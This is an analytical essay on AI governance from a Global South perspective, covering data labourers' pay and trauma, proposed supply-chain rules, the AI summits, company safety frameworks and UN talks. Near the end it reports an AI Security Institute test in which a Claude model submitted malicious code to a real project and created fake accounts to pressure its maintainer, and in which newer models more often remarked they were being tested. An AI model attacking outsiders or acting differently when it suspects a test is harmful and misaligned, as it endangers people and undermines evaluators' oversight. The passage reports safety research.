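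Gurumurthy and her co-authors concluded that economic necessity was central, and rejected an earlier claim that Indians join such platforms for reasons beyond money, but their interviews are more mixed. A mother of two whom they call Ranjani said that her upper-middle-class family did not need her income. She had made about $10,000 in a normal year, loved the platform and wanted it to make her permanent. Others were supporting households whose main earner had lost his job. The study is good evidence of how the work felt, but it covered only 11 women from similar backgrounds, all of whom still used the platform, so it is poor evidence of how common their experiences were. Much of the work also involved surveys and shopping receipts, which have little to do with training a chatbot.

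### Newer evidence on pay and mental health

*The Invisible Layer* (Sanjay, Gebrekidan and colleagues, 2025), a November 2025 brief to the T20, covers the whole AI supply chain rather than one platform. It lists the low wages, surveillance, sudden dismissal and refusal to pay that data workers face, and it counts content moderation and adversarial testing of models as data work. It recommends that the G20 develop a due diligence framework requiring AI companies to look for abuses along their supply chains and answer for them. Gurumurthy is not among the four authors, one of whom, Fasica Gebrekidan, has been a content moderator.

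A second 2026 report from GIZ describes tiny contracts, a lack of written terms and constant monitoring of workers in South Asia, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. It also links the growth of outsourcing to high youth unemployment, which explains why people accept these conditions.

Good figures on pay are harder to find. The Social Science Research Council reports that workers who label and generate training data earn less than $2 an hour, but that figure is undated and covers three continents. An hourly rate also leaves out unpaid time, such as the hours the women in the 2021 study spent at their screens waiting for tasks.

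The evidence of psychological harm is stronger for moderators than for people who label photographs of streets. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung describes research by data workers in which moderators in Nairobi said they took dangerous drugs to cope with the violence they watched every day. In December 2024, lawyers for former Facebook moderators in Nairobi filed medical reports of post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 of the moderators. We can't infer the rate among all moderators from people who were suing their employer, but 140 diagnoses at one site are enough to treat the work as hazardous.

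### The proposed rules, and Meta's move to Ghana

Shobhit S. and Sanjay propose four main protections in their brief on the New Delhi roundtable:

- **Disclosure.** Companies would reveal who does the work, through which subcontractors and on what conditions. Governments would not permit the use of an AI system without this information.
- **Rights regardless of contract.** Minimum wages, social security, safety rules and collective bargaining would cover freelancers as well as employees.
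- **Joint and several liability.** A worker could claim the full amount she is owed from any company in the chain. If a court awarded her $5,000 and the subcontractor had gone bankrupt, the developer would pay all of it and could then try to recover the money from the others.
- **Limits on traumatic content.** Employers would cap exposure and provide psychological care, and workers could refuse harmful tasks without losing their jobs.

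Shobhit S. and Sanjay, citing the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, report that Meta moved moderation work to Ghana after lawsuits and publicity over conditions in Kenya, and kept similar labour practices. The timing makes it likely that the lawsuits contributed to the move but doesn't prove it. The moderators' job is mainly to keep violent posts off social media, so the work would exist without generative AI.

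Disclosure would not have stopped Meta's move to Ghana, but it would have made the move public at once, and Ghanaian unions and regulators could have prepared for it. Extending rights to freelancers would have changed less for these moderators, because outsourcing firms employed many of them directly, but it would do far more for the Kenyans on Remotasks.

Joint liability would have mattered most, because Meta would still have owed the Kenyan moderators whatever a court awarded them, even if it had changed contractors and countries. Kenya's Court of Appeal took a step towards this in September 2024, when it ruled that the moderators could sue Meta in Kenya even though a contractor had employed them. The ruling settled only where they could sue, and Ghanaian workers can't rely on it.

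The limits on traumatic content would be the most expensive protection, because a person or a program still has to review the videos. If Ghana halved the hours that each moderator could spend on them, Meta would need twice as many moderators for the same videos, or would have to leave more of the decisions to software. That is a reasonable price for preventing serious illness, but a company would consider it when choosing between Accra and a city without such limits.

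### Whether the jobs are good, and whether they will stay

Many data workers may be better off than they would be without the work. A worker paid $2 an hour for 40 hours a week earns $4,000 over 50 weeks, about twice Kenya's annual GDP per head. Ranjani's $10,000 was about five times India's. Varanasi, Siddarth and colleagues found in *Feeling Proud, Feeling Embarrassed* (2022) that low-income Indian women had few chances of paid work and struggled to get their families' permission even for platform work. Several women in Gurumurthy's study had families who would not let them work outside the home.

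These facts count against any policy that would simply end the work. They are a weaker argument against paying people for work they have already done, because a company can cheat workers even when the job is better than their alternatives. One woman's friend told the researchers that Amazon had frozen $400 of the woman's earnings, so earning that money left her no better off. Average income is also a poor measure of how the work has affected a moderator who can no longer sleep.

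The risk that rules drive jobs away is more serious, and Meta's move shows that companies can relocate. Gurumurthy and her co-authors half conceded this in 2021, when they called for an international minimum wage for platform work, partly because it would help workers in rich countries by limiting offshoring. Less offshoring means fewer jobs in Tamil Nadu. They also cited a proposal that platforms pay everyone the minimum wage of the richest country they recruit from, which would remove much of the reason to hire Indians. A wage floor tied to local living costs would drive away fewer jobs.

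Even sensible minimum pay rules can help workers less than expected. Participants in Bengaluru told Shobhit S. and colleagues that when New York set minimum pay for ride-hailing drivers, platforms took on more drivers, so each had less work.

Rules would deal with relocation better if they applied to the sale of the AI system instead of the place of work. A company that had to document its labour conditions before selling in Europe would still have to do so if it moved from Nairobi to Accra. Only governments with large markets could enforce this, and Shobhit S. and Sanjay report that rich countries' objections weakened South Africa's attempt to put labour and mining into the G20's work on AI governance. A due diligence law could also harm the people it should protect, because a buyer may find it cheaper to drop a small Kenyan subcontractor than to inspect it.

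Technology may eliminate some data annotation jobs regardless of what governments do. Developers increasingly use AI models to rate other models' answers, and they can train models in mathematics and programming on problems whose answers a computer can check. In September 2025, xAI laid off about 500 general data annotators while planning to hire many more specialists. This shift towards specialists might benefit a doctor in Nairobi, but it would not help most of the people who draw boxes around pedestrians in images.

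Total demand was still growing in late 2025, however. In December, Runyon wrote that AI's rapid growth had increased demand for this work, and Shobhit S. and Sanjay describe India's older outsourcing firms moving into labelling and model training. An earlier World Bank note, *Can Poor, Vulnerable, and Low-Skilled Workers Also Access Digital Jobs?*, also found significant growth in small online tasks. Total demand can grow even as work shifts towards experts, and none of these sources shows how many ordinary labelling jobs will remain in Kenya or India.

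That uncertainty strengthens a less prominent demand in the New Delhi brief. Shobhit S. and Sanjay object to spending public money on training people for narrow labelling jobs that serve companies' short-term needs. They note that India's government encourages small firms to create such jobs. Someone trained only to tag images has few other skills to use when a model can do that work. Training that also covered statistics or programming would cost more, but its value would not depend on one kind of task.

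## From voluntary safety promises to binding international rules

Under "responsible AI", companies promise to make their products fair and safe through ethical principles, internal reviews and voluntary standards. Gurumurthy's main objection is that these measures do not change who owns AI or how it is produced. For example, a developer can keep every safety promise it has made and still underpay the people who label its data.

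In the New Delhi brief, Shobhit S. and Sanjay also complain that "AI safety" confines governance to "technical and often speculative risks" and neglects existing inequalities. Gurumurthy and Chami argue in Bot Populi that the harms follow from how the industry makes its money, though its leaders treat them as aberrations to tinker with.

In April 2024 Gurumurthy described trust as "purpose integrity". She seems to mean that an AI system deserves trust only while it serves the purpose that justified building it. If the start-up sold patients' questions to an insurer, the Nairobi chatbot would lack purpose integrity even if its answers were accurate. Somebody would need the authority to define the purpose, though, and a model built for an agreed public purpose can still do things its developers never intended.

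### The summits from Bletchley to Delhi

Gurumurthy and Chami describe the AI summits as a retreat from a good start. They write that participants at Bletchley Park in November 2023 agreed that governments should presume a model dangerous until someone proves it safe. The governments made no such commitment in the declaration they signed, so they had less to retreat from at later summits. The sentence that Gurumurthy and Chami quote probably comes from a chair's summary of a discussion.

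By their account, the Seoul summit in May 2024 narrowed safety to dangers such as AI help with chemical or biological weapons, and dropped the state's duty of care to its people from the agenda. At the Paris summit in February 2025, US Vice President J.D. Vance attacked excessive regulation. The final statement only "noted" the companies' voluntary commitments, and the United States refused to sign it, as did Britain, which had started the summit series. The Delhi declaration of February 2026 still relied on "industry-led voluntary measures".

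Gurumurthy and Chami's account of the Delhi summit holds up. The South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, counted 92 signatories by March 2026. In its policy brief, Narayanan and Danish describe two voluntary commitments by AI companies, one to improve understanding of how people use AI and the other to test models in more languages and cultural settings. Narayanan and Danish still think much better of the summit than Gurumurthy and Chami do, because it put developing countries' priorities at the centre.

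Sequera Buzarquis, who writes for the Paraguayan digital rights group TEDIC, takes a position closer to Gurumurthy's. In *Towards Building AI Governance from a Global South Perspective*, she reports that the organisers in Paris and Delhi kept civil society out of the negotiations.

Gurumurthy and Chami also say that countries scaled back AI regulation in 2025. The European Union has since provided better evidence for this by delaying the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems 16 months (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*), although the law's transparency rules took effect in August 2026. But Gurumurthy and Chami left out new laws in California and New York, which bear on their harshest claim.

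### Whether the Seoul promises were empty

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks explaining how they measured severe risks and what level of risk they considered intolerable. They also promised not to deploy a model that exceeded that level. Gurumurthy and Chami call these "empty promises that did not see the light of day".

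That is factually wrong. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks by the time of the summit and have revised them since. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon followed by February 2025. At least one framework changed what a company did. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached one of the framework's thresholds for helping people make weapons.

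It would have been fairer to call the voluntary promises weak. Mistral missed the February 2025 deadline, and xAI met it only with a draft. Each company sets its own thresholds, decides whether a model has crossed them, and can change them. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, which is when the public would need those requirements most.

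Legislators have since made part of the promise compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish frameworks, gives them 15 days to report critical incidents and protects whistleblowers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report. Both became law in 2025, before the Bot Populi essay appeared, and require the kind of document that companies had first written voluntarily.

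The penalties are small. A first violation in New York costs at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. Neither law affects who owns a model or what data workers earn, so Gurumurthy's larger complaint still applies even though the promises led to laws.

### How a baseline becomes a redline

The New Delhi brief has baselines and redlines for markets, labour, ecology and democracy. The one on ecological disclosure shows the method well. Applied to the Nairobi chatbot, it would work like this:

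1. The baseline requires the developer to measure the energy, water and materials attributable to the model, publish the figures and the method, and let an independent auditor check them.
2. The developer publishes only a total for all its data centres, which also run its email service and search engine.
3. The auditor can't tell how much the model used, so the developer has breached the baseline.
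4. The breach crosses a redline, and governments must not permit the model, however useful it is to the clinic.

By contrast, a ban on a particular use applies regardless of how the system was trained. The EU's AI Act forbids social scoring even if a developer trained the system cleanly, and it would not forbid a medical chatbot because of the water used to train it. Shobhit S. and Sanjay also want bans of this kind, such as on autonomous weapons and deepfakes designed to mislead voters.

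They also want to prohibit systems that exceed "defined ecological thresholds", but they don't define the thresholds or say who would set them. They would base limits on local conditions, which makes sense for water. But a developer might train a model in Iowa, run it in Ireland and sell it in Nairobi. Kenya's regulator could block the service, and the clinic would lose access to it, but the regulator couldn't inspect the site in Iowa. Small countries would need a shared auditor, or would have to rely on countries with large markets to enforce the rule, as with the labour protections.

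Read literally, the strictest redlines would halt most current development of advanced AI. Shobhit S. and Sanjay would bar every AI system without figures for its energy and water use, though they report that companies don't disclose enough to attribute such use to particular systems. They would also forbid developing any system without a full life-cycle assessment, and they propose no transition period. Their redline against market structures that entrench concentration is even harder to satisfy, because a developer can't correct the structure of a whole market.

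The disclosure rule is more practical than their own evidence suggests. In July 2025 Mistral published a life-cycle analysis of one of its large models, and the next month Google estimated how much energy and water a typical Gemini text prompt uses. Each company chose what to count, so the figures are hard to compare, but they show that system-level measurement is possible. With a common method and two years' notice, this redline would be a fairly ordinary reporting requirement, but if governments applied it immediately, the clinic would lose its chatbot.

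### Precaution and unequal duties

The Global Digital Justice Forum, a coalition that includes IT for Change, took similar demands to the UN in May 2026. In its written submission, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the coalition asked for binding standards, risk assessments before companies deploy high-risk systems, and audits afterwards. It also proposed that the "CERN for AI" be a publicly financed network of research centres around a central hub.

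The coalition wants all of this to follow a "precautionary approach". A developer would have to show that a system was acceptably safe, whereas today a regulator usually has to show that it is harmful. This would delay new systems, and a clinic with too few nurses may lose more by waiting for proof than by using an imperfect chatbot. The burden of proof should therefore be heavier for a model that could help someone make a weapon than for the clinic's chatbot.

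Gurumurthy and Chami also borrow the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" from climate law. Under the UN climate convention of 1992, every country has a duty to protect the climate, but rich countries must do more because they emitted the most and can afford the most. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 therefore set binding targets only for industrialised countries. Gurumurthy and Chami write that in AI, too, "the powerful and the plunderers must bear a heavier burden".

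They give no formula for dividing the burden. One possibility is to divide it in proportion to computing power. Tanner and colleagues report that the UN's scientific panel on AI found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. According to the South Centre, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion global fund for AI at the Delhi summit. Based on those shares, the United States would pay $2.25 billion into the fund, China $450 million and all other countries together $300 million.

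China counts as a developing country under the climate convention but would be the second-largest payer here, so negotiators couldn't simply reuse the convention's lists. The American share is a bigger problem. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, partly because it set no targets for China and India. The US government also threatens tariffs over digital taxes, so it is unlikely to agree to pay $2.25 billion.

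The principle is easier to apply to companies. New York already does something similar with its $500 million threshold, which puts duties on the largest developers but not on start-ups.

### What the UN dialogue produced

The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Beforehand, two coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, called for "a South-led AI paradigm" (Lean, 2026, *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*). In their joint statement, they said that AI had "consolidated the neocolonial structures of development", according to CADE, a civil society project on digital policy.

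Guterres opened the meeting with four priorities that did not include ownership: safety, human rights, capacity and transparency, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). More than 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

The Dialogue ended with a summary by its co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, and no treaty. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives the four points on which they saw views converging:

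- AI holds promise for development if countries build capacity as well as gaining access.
- Divides in computing power, data and skills require sustained investment.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

The first two points are close to what Gurumurthy has argued for years. The South Centre's *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026* (2026) also warned that access without the capability to use AI "does not amount to inclusion". But the four points include no binding standards, no differentiated responsibilities and no new source of money.

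Southern governments are part of the reason. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) points out that the joint statement by China and the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, never mentions human rights. It suggests that access to technology is the theme most likely to produce commitments. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first in the consultations before the meeting, while most other groups put safety first.

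The governments Gurumurthy wants to empower mostly ask for more AI, which is awkward for her because her coalition warns that closing the gap could bring poorer countries into an unfair industry on bad terms. The groups that ranked safety first may be easier allies, since the Global Digital Justice Forum itself chose "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" as one of its priorities.

On 23 November 2026 Guterres went further and asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026). The timetable is ambitious because his term ends on 31 December and the Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027.

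The United States and China are also building rival groups. In June, 34 countries joined an American statement in favour of growth through AI, and in July, 29 signed an agreement to set up China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Even if Guterres gets his framework, it could manage risks well without changing ownership.

### Severe risks also reach Nairobi

Abungu and colleagues, writing for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, argue that severe risks from advanced AI also fall on the Global South. If someone used AI to design a dangerous virus, the virus would reach Nairobi no matter who owned the model, and Nairobi's hospitals would have fewer resources to fight it than London's. Kenyans would be bearing a risk that a few foreign companies had chosen to take, and Gurumurthy's reasoning about dependency gives them grounds to object.

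Changing who owns a model would not remove the danger. A powerful model trained by a public laboratory or a cooperative in Chennai could deceive its users for the same technical reasons as one trained by a private company. Paying data workers fairly is right, but it doesn't make a model's behaviour predictable.

Evidence of such behaviour has grown since the New Delhi brief came out in April 2026. In a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). The model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person, even though it often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful.

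The institute ran the test with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, and it reports that no harm resulted. Newer Claude models attacked less but also said more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement hard to interpret. The incident shows a leading model deceiving and attacking an outsider, so it is no longer accurate to call that kind of risk speculative, though one contained incident doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely.

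The phrase also conflicts with the brief's own principles. Shobhit S. and Sanjay want to apply the precautionary principle to AI infrastructure, and that principle is meant for serious harms that haven't yet been proved. The UN's scientific panel applies the same reasoning to advanced AI, since it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. It would be inconsistent to want precaution about water use that companies haven't measured but set aside severe risks for lack of proof.

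Their complaint about attention is stronger, because diplomats have limited time and a summit about biological weapons may never get to the wages of data workers. That is a good reason to put wages on the agenda, but it doesn't make the weapons less important.

### Audits, and the problem of open models

Both camps distrust companies that assess their own work. Shobhit S. and Sanjay want independent auditors to check ecological claims and the algorithms that shape public debate. The Global Digital Justice Forum cites the International AI Safety Report 2026 to argue that voluntary commitments have failed. Sequera Buzarquis criticises the narrow meaning of "safety" but asks for common safety thresholds, cross-border incident reports and compulsory audits before companies deploy high-risk systems. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison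 Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

One institution could serve both agendas. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes a framework that would combine common testing of the most advanced models with fairer access to AI. An inspectorate with the legal power to enter a developer's premises could test a model for dangerous behaviour and also ask for the developer's water records and subcontractors' names, though it would need different specialists for each job.

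Open-weight models are harder to agree on. A free model is the Nairobi start-up's best way to escape its supplier's terms, but others worry about misuse, because anyone can remove the model's safeguards and nobody can recall it. Gurumurthy's demand for precaution raises the same difficulty, because a developer can hardly prove that a model is safe when strangers can alter it.

Limiting the strictest tests to the most capable models would help, since a clinic rarely needs such a model. Open-weight models trail closed ones by months, and regulators could also use that time to study what a given level of ability makes possible before anyone can download a model that has it.
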